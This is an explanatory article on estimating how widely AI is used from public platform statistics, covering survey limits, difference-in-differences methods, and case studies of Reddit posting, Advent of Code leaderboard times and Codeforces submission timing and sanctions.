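# Inferring the Spread of AI Use from Public Platform Statistics

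## How a public statistic can show that people are using AI

AI diffusion is the spread of AI use through a population, including how many people use it, how much, and for what. Since late 2022, much of that use has involved large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write prose and code, such as those behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Researchers outside AI companies often study this spread through websites where people do things that AI can now do too. Question forums publish counts of questions, freelance markets publish job posts, and contest sites publish finishing times, and some of these numbers have shifted since capable AI tools appeared. For example, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, fell after ChatGPT came out, and several research teams have interpreted this as a sign that programmers were asking AI instead of each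 other.

AI companies hold the most direct evidence of use. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used OpenAI's internal records to count 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week from 700 million users by July 2025. Outsiders cannot repeat that count. According to del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, only researchers inside the leading labs have detailed chat data, and the data Anthropic has released about its chatbot Claude are too aggregated for most empirical work. Even complete logs would contain nothing about people who do not use the product. Logs from different chatbots also differ in the tasks they record. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared the work tasks in three chatbots' logs with those in their own survey, and every pairwise correlation was below 0.4.

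Surveys offer another way to measure AI use, but they started late and depend on what people are willing to report. Bick and colleagues survey about 5,000 American adults each quarter, but they added questions about generative AI only in August 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT's release, so their series has no baseline from before the release. Estimates also vary widely between surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, cites a comparison of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. The economist Haltiwanger called the existing information "not great" in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026).

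People underreport their AI use partly out of embarrassment. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*. The students and their peers are the same population, so on average the two answers should match. The true figure probably lies between them, because classmates who rely on AI are easier to notice than those who don't, which could push the peer estimate too high.

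Platform statistics avoid some of the problems with surveys. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe them as digital trace data, the by-products of writing code, posting jobs or asking questions online. These data don't depend on people remembering or admitting that they used AI, and the archives often go back years before ChatGPT, which gives the baseline that the surveys lack. But forums count questions and job sites count jobs, not AI use, so researchers have to infer it.

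### Three quantities that can move apart

A platform statistic may track the share of people who use AI, how much they use it, or the human activity that AI displaces. These measures did not all move together in the year after ChatGPT's release. The share of people using it rose steeply, as weekly users went from zero to more than 100 million. But the earliest group of users sent somewhat fewer messages over 2023 than at first, according to Chatterji and colleagues. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) reports no decline in posts to Reddit's advice boards over the first six months, although these boards handle the sort of question that a chatbot can answer.

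Even the share depends on whom one counts. Allen compares three American figures from the end of 2025: 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of the labor force used generative AI at work, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Most of the difference comes from counting firms rather than workers, since large firms employ more people and are more likely to adopt AI. Counting only daily users would also lower the share, since fewer than a third of the 41% had used generative AI every day in the previous week.

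A falling count most directly measures displacement, and it is hard to infer the number of users from it. Suppose that the members of a forum all post equally often, and that AI cuts the number of posts by 22%. This could happen because 22% of the members stopped posting, because 44% posted half as often, or because everyone posted 22% less. The count determines only the product of two unknowns, the share of members who switched and how much each of them cut back. A member who uses AI every day to plan meals but posts as often as before adds to the share of members using AI and the amount they use it, but doesn't change the forum's count.

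### A break in one series and a comparison of two

Whatever quantity researchers want to infer, they need a counterfactual, meaning what the statistic would have been without AI. They cannot observe it, so they have to estimate it, and there are two basic ways to do so.

The simpler way uses a single series. The researcher fits a trend to the months before an event, extends it past the event, and compares it with what happened. Suppose a forum had 110 posts a month two years ago, 100 a year ago, just before the event, and 70 now. The forum was already losing 10 a year, so the extended trend gives 90 for now. The shortfall is therefore 20 posts a month, rather than the 30 that a plain before-and-after comparison would give. Statisticians call this an interrupted time series. Its weakness is that the shortfall also includes the effects of anything else that happened around the same date. *Standards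 of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science*, a set of guidelines for evaluating public programs, warns that for this reason a series with only a treated group rarely has one clear interpretation.

The second way takes the counterfactual from another group. Difference-in-differences is the change in an exposed group minus the change over the same period in a comparison group:

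$$\text{DiD} = (Y_{\text{exposed, after}} - Y_{\text{exposed, before}}) - (Y_{\text{comparison, after}} - Y_{\text{comparison, before}})$$

If the same forum falls from 100 posts to 70 in a year, while a comparison forum on a subject where AI is of little help falls from 100 to 90, the difference between the two changes is (70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −20. The first forum would have had 90 posts if it had followed the comparison forum, so its 70 posts are 20 (22%) fewer than the comparison implies.

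The percentage is usually the safer number. If the comparison forum were ten times larger and fell from 1,000 to 900, the subtraction in raw posts would give −30 + 100 = +70, as though AI had brought the smaller forum 70 extra posts. In proportions nothing has changed: one forum kept 70% of its posts, the other kept 90%, and the gap is still 22%. Researchers therefore tend to work in logarithms, and with many forums and many months they fit a regression such as

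$$\log(1 + y_{st}) = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \delta D_{st} + \varepsilon_{st}$$

Here $y_{st}$ is the number of posts on forum $s$ in month $t$, $\alpha_s$ is that forum's usual level, $\gamma_t$ is the shift common to all the forums that month, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is noise. $D_{st}$ equals 1 for exposed forums after the event and 0 otherwise, so $\delta$ is the difference-in-differences. Ibrahim and Zaki use this form, with a separate $\delta$ for each type of board.

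This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed alike without the event. Researchers can't check this assumption for the period after the event, but they can check whether it held earlier. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 advice boards with 90 hobby boards, on topics such as knitting and houseplants, and then reran the analysis at 66 pretend launch dates before ChatGPT existed. A sound comparison should give roughly zero at those dates, and the average for the advice boards was close to zero. At the real date they estimated a 5.1% rise in posts, with a margin of error that rules out any fall larger than 3.4%. This is good evidence against large-scale displacement on Reddit in the first half-year, though a fall of two or three percent is still possible.

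The other standing worry is spillover, an effect of the event on the comparison group, which can make the estimate too small or too large. Suppose that AI also accounts for 4 of the 10 posts the comparison forum lost. Without AI that forum would have had 94 posts, so the true loss on the exposed forum is 24 and the estimate of 20 is too small. Suppose instead that 4 people who would have posted on the exposed forum moved to the comparison forum. Without them the comparison forum would have had 86 posts, so the true loss is 16 and the estimate is too large. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) cites a study of a new Beijing subway line in which workers whose commutes had not changed seemed to benefit too, so the estimate was a lower bound. For AI, the first kind of spillover seems more likely, since few online activities are completely beyond its influence.

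### The release of ChatGPT as the event

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and by 5 December more than a million people had registered. Most studies of platform statistics use the release date. The release was abrupt, and OpenAI did not time it with any forum or job market in mind, so it may serve as a natural experiment. A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that affects some groups and not others, which lets researchers compare them.

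ChatGPT's release date does not cleanly separate the periods before and after AI use began. Some people were already using AI, since OpenAI had deployed GPT-3, an earlier language model, and Codex, a model for writing code (OpenAI, 2022). Use then climbed for years after the release. Chatterji and colleagues report more than 100 million weekly users after one year and almost 350 million after two. A study that stops six months after the release captures only the start of this growth, while one that runs for three years also includes many unrelated events.

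The larger difficulty is that the release was close to worldwide. If every group is exposed to the event on the same day and to the same degree, no group can serve as the counterfactual. In the regression above, $\gamma_t$ absorbs any effect that hits all forums equally in a given month, along with the season and the state of the economy, so $\delta$ comes out as zero however large the effect was. In the two-forum example, if AI had cut both forums by 30%, the estimate would be zero. The design can recover only the extra effect on the more exposed group, so it requires groups whose exposure really differs.

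Researchers have found such differences in several places. Ibrahim and Zaki compare kinds of question, reasoning that a chatbot can replace a reply about tax forms more easily than a conversation about somebody's quilt. Studies of freelance work compare kinds of job. Other differences are geographic. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study that used the ban to see how programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub fared without it. A ban allows a second test, because the tool's effect should fade when people lose access to it. However, this ban was short, and some Italians may have evaded it through virtual private networks. Companies can also create differences. The petition site Change.org introduced an AI writing tool region by region, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025)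 used Australia as the comparison. This isolates the effect of the site's own tool, since Australians could still use ChatGPT.

### Five questions for any shift

*The Free Caesareans Policy in Low-Income Settings* explains, for a reform in Mali, why researchers who evaluate health policies from hospital records worry about changes in the population, changes in the method of measurement, and other events at the time. The same worries apply to platform statistics, and AI adds to them. Five questions cover most of the ways a shift in these statistics can mislead.

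1. Was there a trend before? The largest effect that Ibrahim and Zaki estimated was an 18% fall in posts to Reddit's curiosity boards, where people ask strangers to explain things for fun. It was statistically significant, and it fits the idea that people now ask a chatbot. But these boards had been losing about 18% a year against the hobby boards for at least five years before ChatGPT, so the trend accounts for the whole fall.

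2. Did something else happen at the same time? In June 2023 many Reddit communities restricted posting in protest at the company's new prices for data access, and for that summer posts to the advice boards, measured against the hobby boards, stood about 40% above their level before ChatGPT. In 2024 Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and began to place AI-written summaries above its search results. Over 2024 and 2025 posts to the advice boards were up 24% against the controls, and Ibrahim and Zaki decline to credit or blame ChatGPT for it.

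3. Did the composition shift? A change in who takes part, or in what they post, can move an average though no individual has changed. A steady count can hide the same thing, if machine-written posts fill the places of people who left. Ibrahim and Zaki tested for this with software that scores how machine-like a text is. They found that AI-written posts had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more on advice boards than on hobby boards, where it would take 5.1 points to hide the smallest decline that others had reported for Reddit. The test is suggestive rather than final, since for three of the four LLMs they used to calibrate it the upper end of the range passes 5.1.

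4. Did the instrument change? A platform may alter how it counts, what it allows or what it asks, and the statistic then moves by itself. The US Census Bureau supplied an unusually clear case in November 2025. It had been asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and it changed the wording to "any of its business functions". Measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) describes, with no surge in actual use. Websites do this more quietly. One study of the visitors that ChatGPT sends to a single site, *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026), had to allow for a new bot filter that altered the counts partway through.

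5. Did people adapt to being measured? Once a contest bans AI or a teacher starts looking for telltale phrases, people who use AI have a reason to slow down or to edit the phrases out, and the signal can weaken while use goes on growing. Ibrahim and Zaki concede that their test would miss text that somebody had reworked to get past detectors. The pressure can also reverse. Allen suggests that employees may have hidden their AI use in the early days, when firms worried about security, and that executives may now feel pushed to report it as proof of efficiency.

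## Advent of Code: fastest times and hundredth-place times

Advent of Code is a set of small programming puzzles that the developer Eric Wastl has published every December since 2015. A puzzle unlocks each day at midnight US Eastern time, starting on 1 December. Each puzzle has two parts, and solving the first unlocks the second. Participants write a program in any language and submit only its answer, so Wastl has no record of how they got it.

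Until 2024, Advent of Code published 25 puzzles a year, and a global leaderboard listed the first 100 people to solve each part of a puzzle, with their times to the second. First place earned 100 points and hundredth place earned 1 (Advent of Code, 2024). The fastest time and the hundredth-place time are two useful statistics for each part.

The table gives each year's fastest solve time for any puzzle part and the hundredth-place time for the first part of the opening puzzle, which is usually among the easiest. The two times have moved very differently since 2022.

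| Year | Fastest solve of the year (seconds) | Hundredth solver, opening puzzle (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26 | 92 |
| 2019 | 23 | 84 |
| 2021 | 26 or more | 65 |
| 2022 | 10 | 76 |
| 2023 | 12 | 98 or more |
| 2024 | 4 | 84 |

The five fastest solves on record all date from 2024. The hundredth solver that year was no faster than in 2019, and 19 seconds slower than in 2021. The archived Advent of Code leaderboard for the first puzzle of 2022 lists the 99th solver at 1 minute 16 seconds, which matches the 76 seconds in the table.

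### Who set the fastest times

Some of the people who set the fastest times said they used AI, so it doesn't have to be inferred. In *Advent of Code, by GPT-3*, the programmer max-sixty published a program that downloads the puzzle, has GPT-3 write Python code to solve it and submits the answer, with up to 200 attempts by default. The program came first on the first part of day 4 in 2022, in 16 seconds, and an earlier version came second on day 3. It used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API rather than ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's release alone can't explain the break in 2022.

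The 4-second solve came on the first day of the 2024 contest, and the same entrant finished both parts in 9 seconds. In *Advent of Code 2024* (2024), a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one participant asked how anybody could read the instructions in 4 seconds. The answer was that the solution was AI-generated and its makers had posted it online.

The fastest times are very good evidence that at least one person used an automated AI system to compete, but poor evidence of how many people did.

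### The arithmetic of first and hundredth place

Statisticians call the $k$th smallest value in a sample its $k$th order statistic. The winning time is the first order statistic of all the racers' times, and the hundredth solver's time is the hundredth. Suppose that $N$ people race and that a share $p$ of them use a tool that beats every unaided racer. The $Np$ tool users then take the top $Np$ places, and everybody else moves down. If $H_{(j)}$ is the $j$th fastest unaided time, the time in $k$th place is

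$$T_{(k)} = \begin{cases} \text{tool speed} & \text{if } k \le Np \\ H_{(k-Np)} & \text{if } k > Np \end{cases}$$

The winning time drops to tool speed once $Np$ reaches 1, while the hundredth-place time does so only once $Np$ reaches 100. Between those values, hundredth place goes to a slightly faster human than before.

This example uses an invented field of 10,000 racers and an invented tool that takes 5 seconds. The unaided times are real and come from the 2022 opener, where 50th place took 63 seconds and 90th place took 73. For this example, we assume that everyone on that leaderboard was unaided.

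| Share using the tool | Tool users | Winning time | Hundredth time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | best unaided time | 76 s |
| 0.01% | 1 | 5 s | 76 s |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 s | 73 s |
| 0.5% | 50 | 5 s | 63 s |
| 1% | 100 | 5 s | 5 s |

A single AI user changes the winning time completely, but ten lower the hundredth-place time by only 3 seconds, and fifty by only 13. The hundredth-place time on opening puzzles had already fallen by 27 seconds between 2018 and 2021, before this AI use began. AI users could therefore have held half the places on an opening-day leaderboard without pushing the hundredth-place time outside its ordinary range.

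The example also assumes that the tool users would not otherwise have made the top 100. If they would have made it anyway, the same people would fill the board, and the hundredth-place time would usually stay the same.

The two times observed in 2024 put bounds on $p$. At least one racer had a fast tool, so $p \ge 1/N$. At most 99 people beat the hundredth solver's time of 84 seconds, so at most 99 can have used AI to do so, and $p \le 99/N$. The upper bound is 99 times the lower one, whatever $N$ is.

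Nobody outside the site knows $N$, the number of people who were racing at midnight. Advent of Code's completion counts include 290,785 people who solved the first part of the 2024 opener, but that is far more than $N$ because it includes people who solved it later that morning or months afterward. Using that count as $N$ would put $p$ between 0.0003% and 0.03%. With a hypothetical field of 5,000, the range is 0.02% to 2%. Times for the whole field would narrow the range, and Codeforces, a larger contest site, publishes the time of every submission.

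Even a precise $p$ would be only the share of racers who used AI at top speed, a much narrower measure than the share of participants who used AI at all. One participant, whose blog post is also titled *Advent of Code 2024* (2024), had Google's Gemini solve 60% of that year's puzzles unaided. He stayed off the leaderboard by waiting ten minutes each night before starting, so his AI use affected neither statistic. In the 2024 edition of the unofficial *Advent of Code Surveys*, about 62% of respondents said they did not use AI at all, so up to 38% may have used it in some way, many times more than any plausible value of $p$. The respondents came mostly from Reddit and Twitter, and the survey's organizer warns against drawing important conclusions from it.

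The opening puzzle is also a bad place to look for movement in the hundredth time. Good racers need about a minute for it, and someone who pastes the text into a chatbot by hand and copies the code back may not be much quicker. On a puzzle that takes good racers fifteen minutes, the same routine would beat most of them if the model can solve it. There is some sign of this in 2024. *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024* (2024), a post on the discussion site The Motte, counts the days on which the leaderboard filled in under ten minutes: 8 in 2021, 8 in 2022, 6 in 2023 and 13 in 2024. The 2024 count is the highest since 2017, but 2020 had 10, long before a chatbot could have been responsible.

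### Easy puzzles against hard ones

The puzzles generally get harder over the month, which allows a second comparison. More competitors, or more motivated ones, should shorten solving times on easy and hard puzzles alike, whereas AI in 2022 should have shortened them only on puzzles it could solve.

OpenAI released ChatGPT the day before the 2022 event began, and Heslin (2023) recalls in *ChatGPT and the Advent of Code Leaderboard* that AI solutions beat the human racers for the first few days. Posts about ChatGPT grew rarer as December went on. The later puzzles had complicated rules, and inputs so large that a naive program would never finish. According to *ChatGPT vs Advent of Code* (2023), the model succeeded unaided on days 1, 2 and 4 that year, and probably on none after day 5.

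The leaderboards fit this account. The winning times on days 3 and 4 of 2022 were 10 and 16 seconds. On days 19 and 22, the fastest solvers of the second part took 24 and 25 minutes, both among the ten slowest wins in the event's history up to then.

ChatGPT could also solve the Day 2 puzzle, but Advent of Code's archived leaderboard shows nobody finishing the first part in under 1 minute 49 seconds. Presumably nobody had an automated system ready that night. A winning time at human speed therefore doesn't mean that AI couldn't solve the puzzle, or that nobody was using it.

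In 2023, the difficulty of the puzzles that LLMs could solve barely changed. *ChatGPT vs Advent of Code* reports that GPT-4 solved both parts of the puzzle on only two of the first twelve days, while the paid version of ChatGPT did so on four. GPT-4 failed a puzzle about a card game that resembled poker but ranked hands differently, because it kept writing code for poker. The post raises the question of whether LLMs had reached a plateau.

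In the 2024 post, the same experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced complete solutions on 15 of 24 days, including each of the first eleven, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so on 11. The count leaves out Day 25, which has no real second part. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, tested OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a chain of reasoning before it answers, on the first eleven days of 2024. It solved 86% of the puzzle parts, often in seconds. The older GPT-4 did much worse on the same puzzles. These were fair tests because the puzzles were too new for their answers to be in the models' training data.

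Models still had weaknesses in 2024. The Day 15 puzzle resembled Sokoban, a game in which the player can push only one box at a time, and both Claude and GPT-4o kept applying that rule even though the puzzle did not have it. But by then models could solve more than half of the month's puzzles, and fewer puzzles were hard enough to serve as a comparison, as the hard ones had in 2022.

Ronacher (2025) had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solve all twelve of that year's Advent of Code puzzles through a web browser and write the blog post about it, *Advent of Slop*. His part was mostly to restart it each day. Newer models fail on few puzzles of this kind. *PerfArena* (2026) tested 13 models on problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practice for job interviews. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 100% of the easy problems and 99% of the hard ones, and the weakest still solved 73%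 of the hard ones. Comparing times on easy and hard puzzles would no longer work as a way to detect AI use, because AI could speed up both.

### Easier puzzles, more racers, more practice

There are at least three ways to explain faster times without AI. The first is that the puzzles got easier. *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024* says that 2024 felt much easier than earlier years, and *2024 Day 25* (2024), a thread on a forum for the Ada programming language, calls that year's last puzzle the easiest the poster can remember. But both judge difficulty partly by how fast the leaderboard filled, which is circular, since AI users fill leaderboards quickly.

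Completion rates are a better check on puzzle difficulty, though people who use AI can raise those too. Of the people who solved the first part of the final puzzle in 2024, 65% went on to collect every star, compared with 66% in 2021 and 64% in 2022. These rates show little sign of an unusually easy year. Easier puzzles may still explain some of the 13 quick days, but not a 4-second solve, because a person would still have to read the puzzle.

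The second explanation is that more people were racing. On average, a larger field has both a faster winner and a faster hundredth place. If the field doubles and the mix of abilities stays the same, hundredth place goes to someone who would have come about 50th before. On the 2022 opener, that would cut the hundredth time from 76 seconds to 63. Between 2021 and 2024, the winning time fell sharply while the hundredth time on the opener rose, so growth in the field alone doesn't explain the change. Before AI arrived, the number of people finishing every puzzle also rose from about 4,100 in 2019 to 14,200 in 2020, but no solve in 2020 or 2021 was faster than the 2019 best of 23 seconds.

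Practice, the third possible explanation, probably accounts for part of the fall in the hundredth time from 92 seconds in 2018 to 65 in 2021, along with growth in the field. But practice should favor people who have been racing for years, and none of the top 20 in Advent of Code's 2022 table appears in the top 16 for 2024. Eleven of them were still in the top 100, the best in 17th place, and the runner-up of 2022 came 24th. Some of this is normal turnover, and people can change their usernames. Still, the results fit Scott Logic's complaint that the 2024 leaderboards had "been overrun by people quite clearly using LLMs".

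If that complaint is right, the hundredth time on the opener may have failed to fall because human racers were leaving. *Advent of Code Surveys* reports a growing share of respondents with no interest in the global leaderboard, and in 2024 many who wrote in their own reason cited AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 AI users join the board while a quarter of the human racers, fast and slow alike, give up. Hundredth place then goes to the 80th fastest remaining human, who would have ranked about 107th in the old field. The hundredth time gets slightly slower, even though AI users hold a fifth of the board.

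### Requests, evasion and the end of the leaderboard

Wastl had no way to enforce a ban on AI. According to Wikipedia's article *Advent of Code*, in 2023 he asked people not to let AI solve puzzles unattended until the day's leaderboard was full, because "the leaderboards are for human competitors". Some complied, including the blogger who waited ten minutes, but others obviously did not. Heslin considered a secret minimum time, below which the site would reject any answer, and concluded that it would make things worse. Fast humans might lose legitimate scores, and a cheater could solve the puzzle at once and wait before submitting. The rule would also have made the statistic less useful, since conspicuous 4-second solves would have become plausible 40-second ones.

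In 2025 Wastl removed the global leaderboard and cut the event to 12 days. He explains on the site's information page that the leaderboard had become one of the largest sources of stress for him, the infrastructure and many users. Some people went far outside the spirit of the contest, and some attacked the site by flooding it with traffic. Many others wrongly decided that they were bad programmers because their times were not competitive.

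That explanation does not mention AI. Wastl discusses AI in a separate answer on the same page, where he advises against using it to solve the puzzles and compares doing so to sending a friend to the gym on your behalf. *2025's 'Advent of Code; Event Chooses Tradition Over AI* (Cassel, 2025) quotes a social media commenter who thought the leaderboard should have been removed when LLMs appeared. AI use may well be part of what Wastl meant by conduct outside the spirit of the contest, but the leaderboard's removal is by itself weak evidence of AI use.

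People can still race on private leaderboards, whose owners set their own rules about AI, but Wastl asks them not to use the data to build a new global leaderboard. The public series therefore ends in 2024, a year before Ronacher's agent solved every puzzle, so there are no later times to check a forecast against.

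## Codeforces: the timing of submissions and the rate of sanctions

Codeforces, the largest site for competitive programming, publishes the time and outcome of every submission, whereas Advent of Code listed only the hundred fastest solvers. A typical round lasts about two hours and has about five problems, generally in order of increasing difficulty. Contestants write a program for each problem, usually at home, and the site runs it against hidden tests and reports at once whether it passed. Only a full solution earns points, and failed attempts carry a small penalty. Division 1 rounds are for the strongest contestants and Division 4 rounds for beginners.

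After each rated round, Codeforces updates everyone's rating with a modified version of the Elo system from chess. In that system, the chance that a contestant rated $R_A$ finishes ahead of one rated $R_B$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points gives a 91% chance. Adding up these chances over the field gives the place a contestant should expect, and anyone who finishes higher gains rating. Ratings run from below 1200 for "newbies" to 3000 and above for "legendary grandmasters".

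Average ratings are a poor measure of AI diffusion because ratings are relative. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI and elite programmers, points out that ratings don't change when the whole pool improves by the same amount. No rating would change, then, if every contestant used AI equally well. If only some did, they would gain rating at the expense of the rest, and the average would stay roughly the same.

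Comparing online results with those from proctored contests can help show whether people are using AI. At major onsite contests such as the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for high school students, organizers search contestants on entry and put them on local networks without internet access. Many of the same people compete online on similar problems without supervision. If their online results improve sharply while their onsite results don't, AI is a plausible reason. *FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the main study of AI use on Codeforces, suggests that sites should review anyone whose rating jumps by 500 points or more while their onsite results stay low.

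This comparison covers few people, and probably not those most likely to use AI. Only strong contestants reach the big onsite events, and in a survey of 207 contestants by Pan and colleagues, higher-rated people used LLMs less (the correlation was −0.23). AI may also affect onsite results, since 43% of respondents used LLMs at least occasionally when practicing. The problems differ every year, so raw scores from different years are not comparable. *When the Scaffold Stays On* therefore compares contestants within the same year, but this also cancels out any effect AI had on all of them equally.

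### Four measures from 336 contests

Pan and colleagues downloaded the records of 336 rated Codeforces contests held between 2022 and 2025. The records cover 4,844,702 participations (one person entering one contest) and 64,277,033 submissions, or about 14,400 entrants per contest and 13 submissions per entrant. The team compared measures of official punishment and of behavior in contests before and after 14 September 2024, when Codeforces announced its AI policy. This analysis did not use onsite results.

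| Measure | Definition | Change after 14 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe sanction rate | Share of entrants whom the site's data label "out of competition" and who have at least one invalidated submission | No spike; slightly lower in Divisions 2 and 3 |
| Mild sanction rate | Share of entrants who remain ordinary contestants but have at least one invalidated submission | No result in the paper |
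| Python share | Share of accepted submissions written in Python or its faster variant PyPy | Marked rise across divisions, though C++ still dominates |
| Evenness of solve intervals | Number of entrants whose accepted submissions come at very regular intervals | Sharp rise in Division 2, Division 4 and Educational rounds |

The rate of severe sanctions was 2% to 3% in Divisions 3 and 4, about 1.8% in Division 2 and 0.18% in Division 1. At 1.8%, an average-sized contest would have about 260 sanctioned entrants. Pan and colleagues conclude that official records capture only a small part of misconduct, since sanctions stayed flat while the two behavioral measures rose.

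A flat sanction rate is weak evidence that cheating was flat, because the rate depends on both the share of people who cheat and the chance of catching them, and neither is known. A rate of 1.8% could mean that 3.6% cheat and the site catches half, or that 18% cheat and it catches a tenth. The chance of catching cheaters probably fell. When Mike Mirzayanov, who founded Codeforces, announced the AI rule, he wrote that the site would keep detecting cheating as before, by looking for contestants whose code matches. Dickey's *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) explains that similarity checkers largely fail to flag code from an LLM because it often matches nobody else's. One contestant who also polices cheating told Pan and colleagues of users who had relied on AI across thirty contests without a single automated flag.

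The severe rate may also rest on a misreading. Pan and colleagues take "out of competition" to mean that the site removed the person from the standings. But Mirzayanov's rule applies to "registered contestants and out-of-competition participants", which suggests that the second term describes another way to take part. If the label in the data has the same meaning, the severe rate mostly describes unofficial entrants, and the sanctions against ordinary contestants are in the mild rate, for which the paper gives no figures.

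The Python share is a noisier signal. AI use could raise it, since a chatbot may answer a pasted problem in Python. But programming courses have been moving to Python for years, so Pan and colleagues decline to attribute the rise to AI. The measure also misses competent cheaters, who would ask the chatbot for C++ because Python is slow and Codeforces enforces strict time limits.

### How even is suspiciously even

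The evenness measure is the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between a contestant's accepted submissions, meaning their standard deviation divided by their mean:

$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Suppose someone's gaps are 10, 11, 10 and 9 minutes. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the CV is 0.07. Gaps of 4, 12, 25 and 40 minutes have a mean of 20.25 and a standard deviation of 13.6, so the CV is 0.67. One would expect the second pattern from a person working through problems that get harder. The first could come from someone who pastes each problem into an AI model, waits, tidies the answer and submits it. Pan and colleagues count a CV below 0.2 as highly uniform and one below 0.05 as extremely uniform.

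The analysis includes everyone with at least three accepted submissions, which can mean only two gaps between submissions. For two gaps $a$ and $b$, the CV simplifies to $|a-b|/(a+b)$, which is below 0.2 whenever the longer gap is less than one and a half times the shorter. Gaps of 12 and 17 minutes would therefore count as highly uniform.

This happens often by chance. Suppose that solves come at random, so that each gap follows an exponential distribution, the usual model for waiting times. The chance of falling below each threshold is then:

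| Accepted submissions | Gaps | CV below 0.2 | CV below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3% | 0.02% |

Real gaps are not exponential, and because the problems get harder, the gaps should be less even than the table assumes. Still, the table gives a sense of scale. Pan and colleagues found tens of thousands of extremely uniform cases. If a quarter of the 4.8 million participations ended with exactly three accepted submissions, chance alone would produce about 60,000 such cases.

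Chance does not explain the rise, but the reported figure is the number of contestants, not their share of the field, so it could have risen because more people entered or because more of them solved at least three problems. AI could cause the latter without producing evenly spaced submissions, by helping people solve a third problem when they would otherwise have stopped at two. Pan and colleagues treat the timing measure, together with what site administrators told them, as a conservative lower bound on automation. The arithmetic does not support that, since many of the people counted may be honest. A stricter measure would use the share of entrants and require at least five accepted submissions.

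Honest contestants can also submit at even intervals, either on purpose or because they are strong. IceHydra (2025) announced a Division 3 round with seven problems in 135 minutes. A contestant who finds none of them hard may spend most of the time reading and typing, which take about as long for each problem. Contestants also copied from one another long before LLMs, and someone receiving solutions from a friend or a Telegram group could submit them at regular intervals too.

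Many AI users would never submit at even intervals. One coach described students who struggled for an hour and then solved three or four hard problems in the last minutes of practice. Accepted submissions at 10, 70, 110, 113 and 116 minutes would fit that description, and the gaps between them have a CV of 0.93, more uneven than the honest-looking example above. Someone who solves the easy problems alone and asks AI for one hard one would probably also have ordinary timing.

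### Two changes in one week

The 2024 breakpoint makes the before-and-after comparison hard to interpret because new AI models and a rule restricting AI use arrived two days apart. OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning models on 12 September, and Codeforces' *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024) dates from 14 September, according to its revision record. A Codeforces thread that sberens started on 12 September collects OpenAI's estimates of the models' ratings on the site. GPT-4o, the older model, was at 808, ahead of only 11% of human competitors. Of the new models open to the public, o1-preview was at 1258 and o1-mini at 1650, which is in the "expert" tier. One user gave o1-mini five problems rated 1600 and it solved three, though published solutions may have been in its training data.

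So in one week AI became much better at contests and Codeforces restricted its use in them. The new models should have increased cheating and the rule should have reduced it, so a comparison that splits the data on 14 September measures only the net effect. The events are also connected, since Mirzayanov justified the rule by the rapid progress of neural networks.

The rule also expanded what counts as an offense. It bans putting a problem into an AI system to get code or a description of the solution, and asking AI to fix a rejected submission. It allows direct translation of the problem and simple code completion. Sanctions did not rise, although one would expect them to when more conduct is forbidden, even if nobody's behavior changed. This fits the view that the site had little means of detecting the newly banned conduct.

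ChatGPT was also available for the last 21 months of the "before" period, which ran from 2022 to September 2024. Pan and colleagues suggest that future work use pre-LLM baselines. Even without older data, they could have plotted each measure by contest to see whether it jumped in September 2024 or had been rising steadily.

### When the problems change too

In Pan and colleagues' interviews, all seven contest problem writers said they did not use AI to come up with ideas, but several now test new problems on a model before release. Three said they would replace an easy problem if AI could solve it instantly. Two others thought that preventing AI use was the platform's job. Several also said that easy problems were shifting from applying a standard template toward short reasoning.

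This is an instrument change, so it can affect the timing data even if AI use stays the same. If the first problems take longer to solve, the difficulty rises less steeply over the round and honest solve times become more even. If setters remove the problems that AI can solve, people who try to cheat get fewer submissions accepted, and their AI use becomes harder to see. The number of visible AI solutions depends on both how many people use AI and how many of the problems it can solve.

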